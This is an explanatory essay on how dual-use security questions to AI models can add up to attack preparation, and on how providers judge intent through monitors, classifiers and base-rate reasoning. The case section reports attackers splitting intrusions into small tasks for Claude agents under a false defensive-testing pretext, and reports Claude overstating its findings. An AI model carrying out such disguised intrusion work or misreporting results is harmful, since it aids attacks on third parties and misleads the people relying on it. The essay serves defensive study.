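# Dual-use security questions to AI models: how ordinary requests can add up to attack preparation, and how providers judge intent

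## Why do defenders and attackers ask the same security questions?

Computer security means protecting computers, networks and their data from unauthorized access. Much of it consists of thinking like an attacker, because defenders have to know how someone might break in. The knowledge is therefore dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards that all security capabilities are dual use. Defenders and attackers now both put their questions to AI models, and their requests can look exactly alike to the companies that run the models.

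### The vocabulary of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone break its security. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Someone who knows about a vulnerability still needs an exploit to use it, and developing one can take a lot of skill. A patch is the software maker's correction of the flaw.

Security specialists describe an intrusion, or unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, as a sequence of steps called a kill chain. Textbooks count the steps differently, but they can be grouped into four. The intruder starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target, such as what software an organisation runs and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. The intruder then enters, perhaps through a vulnerability or with a stolen password. The first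 machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder spreads to others and gains wider permissions along the way. Finally, the intruder copies data, destroys it, or locks it for ransom. Defenders use the same sequence to decide where to block intruders and where to set up alerts.

A penetration test is an attack on a system carried out with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The tester follows much the same steps as an intruder, then writes a report.

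### What each side wants to know

Defenders and attackers both need vulnerability research, the study of how software fails. Programmers ask about it so they can find flaws before their customers do, and the people who maintain existing software ask how serious a reported flaw is and how to fix it. Independent researchers look for flaws in other companies' products, sometimes for "bug bounty" rewards, and students learn the common types of flaw in introductory courses. Attackers want the same knowledge so they can break in. Their work diverges from the defenders' only after they understand the flaw, when defenders write a patch and attackers write an exploit. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch itself. An administrator who asks what a new patch changes, to judge how urgently to install it, is therefore seeking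 information that would also interest someone looking for unpatched machines.

Remote access, which lets people use and manage a computer from somewhere else, is a routine part of computing. Administrators look after hundreds of machines they never touch, support staff take over colleagues' screens, and employees connect from home. All of them have questions about logins, permissions and failed connections. Anthropic counts general IT, networking and cloud administration among the activities with little or no chance of abuse. But an intruder who has got into one machine faces the same problems as an administrator, without the authorization to solve them. The intruder needs to know how to reach the other machines, what each user may do, and how to keep the connection alive. In an attack, these activities are called lateral movement, privilege escalation and persistence, and Anthropic puts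 them in a much riskier category. Some intruders even use largely the same software as administrators, because they work with the tools already on the victim's system, a practice known as living off the land.

Threat detection is the search for signs of a current or past intrusion. Analysts ask what traces intruders leave in logs (the records that computers keep of their own activity), what normal traffic looks like, which alerts deserve attention and how a given piece of malicious software behaves. Large companies employ teams for this, and small firms without one have even more reason to ask. These questions sound defensive, so their use to attackers is easy to overlook. An intruder can use a description of what sets off an alarm to learn what to avoid, and needs that information for as long as it takes to spread through a network and take data, because discovery usually ends the operation.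 Anthropic treats log analysis, threat hunting and incident response as benign, and evading defences and tampering with logs as prohibited. It acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evasion too. They do so because the way to find out whether an alarm works is to try to get past it.

Defenders and attackers also routinely use some of the same tools. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from Irregular, a company that advises on AI security, gives the examples of Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a collection of exploits for testing. Some questions are riskier than others. Irregular argues that basic techniques, up to roughly what an undergraduate would learn, are useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere, so an AI model's answer changes little. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and fewer people have a use for it. This is a sensible way to rank questions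 by danger, but it doesn't show whether the person asking is a defender or an attacker.

### Permission

The overlap between defenders and attackers is complete in penetration testing. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several official definitions of *penetration testing*. One describes evaluators who mimic real-world attacks, often on live systems and real data, with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". Others add that the testers typically work under specific constraints. Testers differ from criminals in that the owner has given them permission to test particular systems within set limits.

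Criminal law draws the line in the same place. Under a central provision of the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*), it is a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The provision does not specify any technique. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. Some other provisions also require intent to defraud or to cause damage. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* likewise has the stated purpose of securing computer material against "unauthorised access or modification".

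Independent researchers often examine products without the maker's invitation, which creates a grey area. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to make such systems or their users safer. The department added that calling something research does not automatically protect it, and gave the example of a person who finds vulnerabilities in order to extort the owners. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site on computer crime, reported legal experts' warning that researchers cannot use the policy as a defence in court and that it does not shield them from civil suits. The policy also makes it harder for an outsider to judge a question,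 because good faith depends partly on what the researcher later does with the answer.

A case from Iowa shows how hard it can be to judge intent from the act alone. In 2019 the state's Judicial Branch hired two penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, to test its computer systems and buildings. They had authority to test five buildings, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract barred them from subverting alarm systems, forcing doors open, or entering areas that require protective equipment. Early on 11 September they set off an alarm at the Dallas County courthouse, waited for the police as their procedure required, and explained who they were. Six law enforcement officials told them they were free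 to go, according to Diaz (2026) in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, but they were arrested anyway. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and in January 2026 the defendants in the men's lawsuit agreed to pay them $600,000.

The officers in that courthouse could question the two men face to face and check their story with the client. An AI model has only the typed question and whatever the asker chooses to add. A few requests reveal harmful intent, such as one for software to encrypt a company's files for ransom, but most do not. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses of the riskier techniques differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the technical wording of a request seldom contains either fact. The asker can say that the owner has agreed, but a liar can write that as easily as an honest tester. Many honest people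 never mention permission at all, such as an administrator who wouldn't think to explain that the server belongs to her own employer.

### The older argument over publishing vulnerabilities

Security specialists faced a version of this problem decades before people could ask AI models questions. A researcher who publishes a flaw in a widely used program warns its users, but also informs everyone who might want to attack them.

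The case for publishing vulnerability details rests on how software companies behaved when researchers kept them private. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier says researchers first sent the details privately to the companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and the companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". The companies started to fix things only when researchers published everything. Schneier's explanation is that a vulnerability mostly hurts the customer, so the maker has little reason to spend money on fixing it until it brings bad publicity.

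The best-known criticism of this practice came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, wrote after a year in which worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines, had caused billions of dollars of damage. All the worms he named exploited vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and file names. Culp feared that such instructions let relative novices build highly destructive software. He also denied that they helped defenders, since an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, much as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Schneier (2001) answered the following month in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, which opened by accusing Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict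 information about vulnerabilities. The security specialist Marcus Ranum complained instead that disclosure was a marketing ploy that had fostered a "grey-market economy in exploits", according to a mailing-list summary by smcalearney (2007), *seeking comments on disclosure articles*.

The copied code Culp cites shows that the worm writers worked from published recipes. It is weaker evidence about what secrecy would have achieved. Software makers had issued patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year before, but few users had installed them, so the machines would have stayed vulnerable even if the details had stayed secret. Nobody can say how long a determined worm writer would have needed to work out the exploit alone. The dispute mostly depends on whether attackers would find the flaw anyway and whether companies would fix it without pressure. Schneier thought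 attackers would find it and companies would not fix it.

Most of the field came to favour a compromise called responsible disclosure, now often called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch, commonly 90 days, and then publishes. Culp had said that most of the community already did much the same, and he supported the practice if the publication left out instructions for exploiting the flaw. Schneier accepted it too, on the condition that the threat of full publication stayed real. The U.S. Government takes a similar view in its charter for handling vulnerabilities that its own agencies find. It holds that disclosing them responsibly is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", though disclosure also has disadvantages. Anthropic cites that position in explaining why it does not block all requests to find vulnerabilities.

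AI has strained the arrangement by speeding up the discovery of flaws. In an abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway argues that models now find exploitable flaws faster than the industry can repair them, and that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort. In an exchange with Greg (2026) on a security mailing list, the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who had agreed on five days of secrecy with Linux distributors. Other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Such cases weaken the arguments for long delays and for secrecy, since a flaw can become public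 without the original researcher's help.

### How an AI model differs from a reference work

A network security textbook contains much of what a novice attacker or defender needs, and a search engine will find a good deal more. But a textbook is written for general readers, who have to work out which chapter applies to their own system and have nobody to ask when the instructions fail. An AI model answers for the specific situation the user describes, and answers again when the user reports the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists three kinds of help that could reduce the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker needs: specialised knowledge, procedural instruction and troubleshooting guidance. A library can supply the first two, but troubleshooting used to require a knowledgeable colleague.

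A model can also work as an agent, using tools to run programs, read the results and choose the next step. Someone using an agent can ask it to do the work and doesn't need to understand an explanation of how. Microsoft's risk scale, as the Forum reports it, reflects this difference. A model rates "low" if it helps people gather public information by answering questions but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack, and the rating rises as the model takes over more of the task. The Forum also points out that a fully autonomous system could work around the clock against many targets at once, while a human operator is limited by skill and hours. Defenders gain from the same abilities, for instance when an agent searches their code for flaws and patches them. Researchers use the term uplift for what an attacker can do with an AI model beyond what the same attacker could do without it,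 and how much uplift attackers get in practice has to be measured.

An AI model usually runs on the computers of a provider, a company that runs the model and offers access to it, so the provider can decide request by request what to answer. This gives defenders an opportunity that publishing a flaw does not, because publication reveals the flaw to everyone and doesn't show who has read about it. Automated systems help the provider. Classifiers sort requests or answers into categories, such as allowed and blocked, and can act before the asker sees anything. Monitors track a model's use and flag suspected misuse, sometimes well after the conversation has ended. Both can link one request to the next through the account, the registered identity under which a person or organisation uses the service. An account still establishes much less than a signed contract with a system's owner, because one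 person may hold several accounts and a whole security team may share one.

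## How can harmless-looking questions add up to attack preparation?

A provider that links an account's requests can read them as a set, and a set can be useful for something that none of its members could achieve. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition. Take a harmful aim h and a series of requests q₁ to qₖ. The series is a harmful combination if the requests together can accomplish the aim and no single one of them can:

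q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ comes from logic and here means "is enough to accomplish". Pramod and colleagues call it direct harm when one message is enough by itself. A filter that checks each message separately may catch direct harm, but it will miss harm that requires a combination of messages.

Pramod and colleagues call it a decomposition attack when a user deliberately splits up a harmful task. The formula doesn't require planning, though, so it also fits the requests of an intruder who asks for help whenever the work gets difficult, even if unrelated requests come in between.

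They also restate the idea in probabilities, from the point of view of a monitor:

P(h | this message) ≈ 0, but P(h | this message and all earlier ones) → 1

Harmless-looking questions can add up in two different senses. Together, the answers may give a person the ability to carry out an attack, or the questions may give an observer reason to conclude that the person intends one. A student's questions over a term could teach her enough to break into something, even though the chance that she means to do so is close to zero.

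There is good evidence that answers to harmless-looking questions can add up to harmful help. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful biology questions. The better-guarded models refused most of these questions when asked directly, but their help with harmless-looking parts still substantially raised an attacker's success. In security, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request partly by how much of an attack's work the model would do by answering it. The paper concedes that a series of low-rated requests can still add up to a serious attack, and so calls its method "necessary but not sufficient".

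The definition is too strict for real cases in one respect. It counts a set of requests as harmful only if they are enough to achieve the whole aim, but an intruder may already know much of what they need and find more with a search engine. The provider then sees requests that are not enough for an attack, even though the person is preparing one.

### What the combination adds

Intelligence agencies have long worked on an assumption that lawyers call the mosaic theory. FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* reproduces the legal scholar David Pozen's definition: items of little or no use individually can take on added significance when combined. For an intrusion, it helps to look separately at how selecting the items, connecting them and applying them to a particular target each add significance.

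Selection matters because there is far too much public knowledge about security for anyone to use all of it. An organisation runs certain versions of certain products, and most known vulnerabilities don't affect them. Finding the few that do takes time and judgement. A short list of those vulnerabilities saves the reader that work, even though every entry on it was already public.

Connection is knowledge of how the pieces affect one another. An intruder's options at each stage depend on what the previous stage produced, so someone may understand every stage and still not see how to get from one to the next. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for American state secrets, applies a similar idea. It allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the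 items do not reveal by themselves and that would merit secrecy.

The application step combines general knowledge with facts about one target. Textbooks describe common types of flaws, and a company's job advertisements may name the products it uses. Someone who puts the two together has learned something specific to that company. Tens of thousands of people have a good reason to understand a type of flaw, but hardly anyone except the people who maintain a company's server and the testers they hire has a good reason to know how the flaw affects that server.

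An AI model can do all of this inside a conversation if the user supplies the details. The user can also do it afterwards with a notebook, and then the provider sees only a few general questions, without seeing how the user combines the answers.

### Why honest people produce the same patterns

Honest people and intruders can ask the same series of questions, not just the same individual ones. A penetration tester's job covers every stage of an intrusion, a defender investigating a break-in asks about the same stages afterward, and a student learns about them all in a course. Any of them can end up with enough answers to carry out an intrusion.

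*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The requests covered eight kinds of task, including network scanning, vulnerability assessment, credential management and log analysis. Every request was legitimate, but together they covered much of what an intruder would want to know. The study analysed each request separately, so it can't show how closely any one student's full series of requests resembled an intruder's.

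A single request seldom reveals intent, as Linder and colleagues also conclude, but many requests from the same user reveal more. How much more depends on how often honest users make the same requests and on how many attackers there are.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 100,000 accounts ask a provider's model about security, and 100 of them are preparing an intrusion. The base rate, the share of users who are malicious, is 0.1%.

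Suppose a kind of question is twice as common among attackers as among honest users, with all 100 attackers and half of the 99,900 honest users (49,950) asking it. If the provider flags everyone who asked, it flags 50,050 accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. The probability that a flagged account belongs to an attacker is about 0.2%, up from 0.1% before flagging.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer more quickly when written in odds:

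odds after the signal = odds before × (frequency among attackers ÷ frequency among honest users)

The odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A signal that is twice as common among attackers as among honest users raises them to 2 to 999. Suppose an account shows four such signals and they are independent, meaning that within each group, showing one signal doesn't change the chance of showing another. Together they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The odds become 16 to 999, so about 1.6% of accounts with all four signals belong to attackers and the rest belong to honest users.

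Suppose there is one more signal, shown by half of attackers and one in 200 honest users, which makes it 100 times as common among attackers. If this signal is also independent of the rest, the odds that the user is an attacker become 1,600 to 999, and the probability rises to about 62%.

| What the account shows | Attackers | Honest users | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security question | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
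| One weak signal | 100 | 49,950 | 0.2% |
| Four weak signals, independent | 100 | 6,244 | 1.6% |
| The same four and the strong signal | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| Four weak signals that always occur together | 100 | 49,950 | 0.2% |
| The same four and the strong signal | 50 | 250 | 17% |

The last two rows drop the assumption of independence. Suppose anyone who asks one of the four kinds of question always asks the other three, because all four come up in the same introductory course. The other three then add no information after the first, so the four signals count as one, and the strong signal brings the probability to only about 17%. A provider that multiplied the four signals as if they were independent would put the probability at 62%, and would be wrong about five accounts in six.

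Security questions tend to come in groups, because a course, a new job or an incident at work prompts several at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a parallel warning about stacked defences. Multiplying each layer's chance of failure assumes that the layers fail independently, but layers built from the same family of models tend to fail together.

Dependence can also make a combination far stronger evidence than its separate signals suggest, which is the best argument for looking at combinations at all. Suppose each kind of question is popular with a different group of honest people, so that few of them ask all four. If only 1,000 honest users did so, instead of 6,244, an account with all four signals would have a 9% chance of being an attacker's. A provider can find out which way the dependence runs only by counting how often the whole combination appears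 among users it knows to be honest and among confirmed attackers, of whom it will have few. Even if only 1,000 honest users asked all four, many of them would presumably be penetration testers, who are the hardest people to tell from intruders. They would also be more likely than other honest users to show the strong signal, so that signal would raise the odds of an attacker by less than its factor of 100.

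### What the arithmetic implies

Asking more security questions is therefore weak evidence of an attack, because many honest people also ask a lot of them. A behaviour is strong evidence only if attackers do it much more often than honest people do. A single sign of unauthorised action can outweigh many security questions. In the example, the strong signal alone would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 9%, nearly six times the probability given all four weak signals. The example does not show which signs providers actually look for or how they weigh them.

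Linder and colleagues use a related measure, how often legitimate users would be expected to make a given request, and treat a low frequency as a hint of malice. This measure leaves out how often malicious users would make the same request. A request can be rare among both groups, in which case its rarity is little help in telling them apart.

The problem is older than AI models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the real cases. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. For two thirds of its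 alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could raise a false alarm on no more than about one record in 100,000. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

Those figures are assumptions too, but recent measurements give similar results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines systems that look for AI agents acting on instructions an outsider has planted. In the published evaluations it audits, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. The paper calculates what the precision of a detector that does well by the usual measure, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, would be if only 2% of sessions were under attack. The result was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct flag.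 At the 0.1% rate in the worked example, about one in 250 of the same detector's flags would be correct. Precision at the 2% rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how much of the harmless activity resembled an attack. Detecting hijacked agents is a different problem from detecting dishonest customers, but security work is full of harmless activity that resembles an attack, so the precision of a monitor of security questions would probably be nearer the bottom of such a range than the top.

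Pramod and colleagues make the same point about tests for misuse, which contain far more misuse than any real service would. No provider can look up its true base rate of misuse either, because its records don't include the attackers it missed.

Signals can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in ordinary security systems, where acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring them all defeats the purpose of the system. A probability of 1.6% is 16 times the base rate, which may justify a closer look but is a poor reason to close an account. Even at 62%, the provider in the example would accuse 31 honest people along with 50 attackers.

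### Can public information become dangerous?

Nearly everything in such a set of answers may already be public. If so, an attacker could have collected it without help, and treating the collection as a threat has no clear benefit.

Officials who decide what governments keep secret have argued for decades over whether harmless pieces of information can add up to a secret. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article in a journal for such officials, argues that a mere collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified, because an adversary who can get the items can also put them together. If a collection of public facts does reveal a secret, the chapter reasons, at least one of those facts must have been secret too and was probably misclassified. The chapter also argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing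 many of them does none either.

The sum works only if the harm from combined pieces equals the total of their separate harms. A lost door key does no harm if its finder doesn't know which house it fits, and a list of addresses alone harms nobody, but a thief with the key and the right address can walk in. By the chapter's reasoning, someone should have protected the key, and officials should assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything already released on the subject. That is reasonable advice for a government that can still withhold a piece, but in computer security the pieces are already public, and defenders need them.

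The objection assumes an expert reader, and it is strong when that assumption holds. A skilled intruder can select and connect public material unaided, so a provider's refusal does little to hinder them. A novice may have access to every page and still not know which ones matter or how they fit together, so help with combining them could be most of the benefit.

On this point the chapter is closer to the reply than it first appears, because its rule covers only collections to which the compiler has added nothing of substance, such as an alphabetical directory of residents. The chapter says a technical handbook or critical review may need protection, because an expert has chosen the reliable material or judged its quality. It finds the same distinction in trade secret law, which lets a company protect a unique combination of elements even if each element is public. An AI model that picks out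 what applies to a user's target, and explains why, makes the same kind of contribution as the expert.

The chapter insists, however, that the effort of compiling public information doesn't by itself make the collection secret. The analogy with state secrets fits attackers least well here, because a foreign intelligence service has staff to do tedious compiling, while a criminal with limited time may give up or choose an easier victim. Saving that criminal a month of drudgery can therefore matter even if the work required no expertise.

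American courts and presidents have leaned towards the mosaic view, though not very clearly. In a 1982 case, a reporter asked for the US Army's readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation said that the rating of a single unit was unclassified. The trial court ordered the release, noting that different people could assemble the same collection by asking for the units one by one. The appeal court reversed the decision and accepted that the full collection was more sensitive than its parts. According to the chapter, the judges relied mostly on the Army's sworn statements that it had always treated the ratings as secret, so the case is weak support for the general principle. The Obama administration's 2009 order is clearer, but it requires the collection to reveal some definite new relationship, not just to be large.

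That condition is worth keeping for AI models, because the reply to the objection can easily justify too much. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) notes that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually use it as an argument. As an argument, it is nearly impossible to refute. Any fact might be the missing piece of some picture, so the theory could support withholding anything or suspecting anyone who asks. A proper argument would have to name what the combination reveals or enables beyond its parts.

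It is also unclear when a growing collection of information becomes attack preparation. The chapter borrows a puzzle about missile silos, in which the location of any one silo is unclassified but the full list of 500 is secret. Nobody had worked out whether a list of 23 or 499 would be secret. A provider that acts on the first piece will stop every student in an introductory course, but if it waits for the last piece, an intruder will already have everything.

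## What do documented cases show?

Companies that run AI models began publishing accounts of attackers among their users in early 2024. When the attackers had asked ordinary questions, the company usually identified them from other evidence, such as the computers they worked from or an email address that had already appeared in a fraud. The activity itself was more revealing if they had set an AI agent to work on other people's systems.

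### State-linked groups in early 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported that five hacking groups with government links had been using OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives the fuller account, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) summarises the same cases. The groups' names come from Microsoft.

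| Group | Link | What it asked about or wanted help with |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Satellite communications, radar technology, simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Experts on North Korea, publicly known vulnerabilities, text for deceptive emails |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | Web and app code, deceptive emails, how malicious software avoids detection |
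| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Companies, security tools, vulnerabilities, debugging, translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Intelligence agencies, prominent people, technical translation, coding errors |

Most of these requests would have attracted no attention coming from anyone else. A journalist might ask who studies North Korea's nuclear programme, and Microsoft compares Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary use of a search engine. A few requests were plainly bad. Crimson Sandstorm wanted phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Salmon Typhoon asked for code that seemed to have a malicious purpose, and the model declined.

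Microsoft found the activity because its analysts already tracked more than 300 state hacking groups and criminal gangs, along with the machines and online identities they used. The analysts told OpenAI what they had seen coming from the infrastructure of these five groups. The companies therefore knew who was asking before they judged the purpose of the questions. This method works only for groups that somebody already watches. The companies would have learned almost nothing from an unfamiliar account's question about a known vulnerability.

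Microsoft and OpenAI closed the accounts. Microsoft had found no significant attack that used the models, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools offered. The reports are good evidence that real attackers ask harmless-looking questions, but they do not show that any of the answers helped in an intrusion.

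### When the requests did not settle the matter

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts "a meaningful share of threat activity" in a gray zone. This includes requests such as translating text, changing code or building a website, which can be innocent or abusive depending on context. In several of the company's cases, that context came from outside the conversation.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used its models for vulnerability research, scripting, translation and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) links the accounts to two groups publicly attributed to China, with which they shared infrastructure. Users of another set of accounts sought help with phishing and scripts. According to OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025), at least one of these accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages.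 The users' interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry also fitted what Chinese intelligence would want to know, although many investors share it.

The requests in a third case were incriminating by themselves, since the users wanted help with programs that steal passwords and control other people's computers. Outside evidence helped identify the users. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel that those groups use.

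The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group, not yet attributed to any country, that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google does not report whether anyone fell for them. The link between research and attack is weaker for a China-based group that compiled details about particular people, some of them in Pakistan. Google saw no attack on those people, but it did see a campaign soon afterwards that included similar targets in Pakistan.

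Other requests in that edition looked even more like office work. A North Korean group that regularly poses as corporate recruiters researched major security and defence companies, their technical jobs and the salaries for them. Real recruiters research the same things. Google writes that the activity blurs the line between professional research and malicious reconnaissance. Another China-based group had Gemini analyse vulnerabilities and draw up test plans. This would have passed for a routine security assessment, but Google treated it as reconnaissance against specific American targets.

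Google disabled the accounts and other assets in these cases and used what it learned to adjust its classifiers and the model. It says it could disrupt the campaigns more broadly because the groups had failed to hide their activity. More careful groups may have asked the same questions without appearing in a report.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected a much more ambitious operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, but does not explain the basis for this attribution. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

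The operators' software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents to carry out. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators presented the work as defensive testing by a security company. The plan connecting the tasks stayed in the operators' software. This was a decomposition attack as Pramod and colleagues use the term, except that the pieces were tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer.

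People chose the targets and made the main decisions: when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring what lay behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

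Anthropic says it detected the campaign because the attack was sustained, and no single task revealed it. The company does not name the pattern that triggered the detection. Its investigators then looked at pace, volume and activity over time. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, which is faster than any person could type. Far more data went into the model than text came out, as one would expect if Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Investigators can see patterns like these only if they examine many requests together, and the campaign ran across sessions that spanned several days.

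Volume and speed show that the work is automated, but they don't prove it is criminal, because a security company that automates tests for thirty clients could produce similar traffic. The targeted organisations can tell whether the work was authorised, because each knows whom it has hired. Anthropic notified those affected where it considered that appropriate, so traffic patterns were soon not the only evidence in the case.

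The intruders obtained user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. At one technology company, they had Claude search the databases and sort the results by intelligence value. They appear to have later passed their access to other teams. Anthropic does not name the victims or estimate the damage. It reports that Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work or important secrets that turned out to be public. The operators had to check its results, which limited how much of the attack could be automated.

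Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It also informed the authorities, improved its classifiers for security misuse and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Research and crime by the same people

The operators of GTG-1002 only pretended to be security professionals, but some attackers do real security research. Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) show how little can be inferred about people from the research they do.

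The first case involves a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, whom Anthropic labels GTG-10007. Two were computing undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group ran vulnerability research around the clock, using Claude agents to examine widely used security products and network equipment. The group found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product and confirmed them on copies in its own laboratory. One of its automated projects, on network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

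The group was also trying to break into government organisations through the same kinds of network equipment it had developed exploits for. It targeted roughly fifty organisations in all, in fields from education and retail to energy and finance. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A provider that saw only the laboratory work might have taken the group for gifted students, because security companies pay people to do work of that kind.

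The projects shared tools, infrastructure and records that carried over from one session to the next, and Anthropic describes them as parts of one coordinated programme. Its account is less clear about what kind of group ran it. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group collected material that matched the priorities of a state intelligence service, but Anthropic names no agency behind it. It also writes that the operators confined their hands-on efforts to victims inside China, which is hard to reconcile with the theft from the Southeast Asian agency unless automated agents carried out the theft. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

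The other case involves a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective whose members steal companies' data and threaten to publish it unless the companies pay. With Claude's help, the attacker broke into a business-software provider and took data belonging to thousands of its customer organisations. The attacker also claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also infiltrated and extorted. Anthropic describes the payments as legitimate and made through the bounty platform HackerOne, but its source is the attacker's claim. Anthropic does not say whether the bounties came before or after the extortion, or whether both used the same flaw.

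If the claim is true, two companies paid bounties for good-faith research to a person who was at some point also blackmailing them. The US Department of Justice's policy on good-faith research does not protect such a person. A provider that asked this attacker for proof of honest work could have received a genuine record of paid bounties. The attacker also seems to have collected honest researchers' bounty reports for reconnaissance on particular targets.

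The theft and extortion exposed the affiliate, and these attacks moved quickly. One breach of a software company took hours from first access to bulk theft, and another went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic banned the accounts it associated with the collective and worked with the authorities, industry partners and victims to limit the damage.

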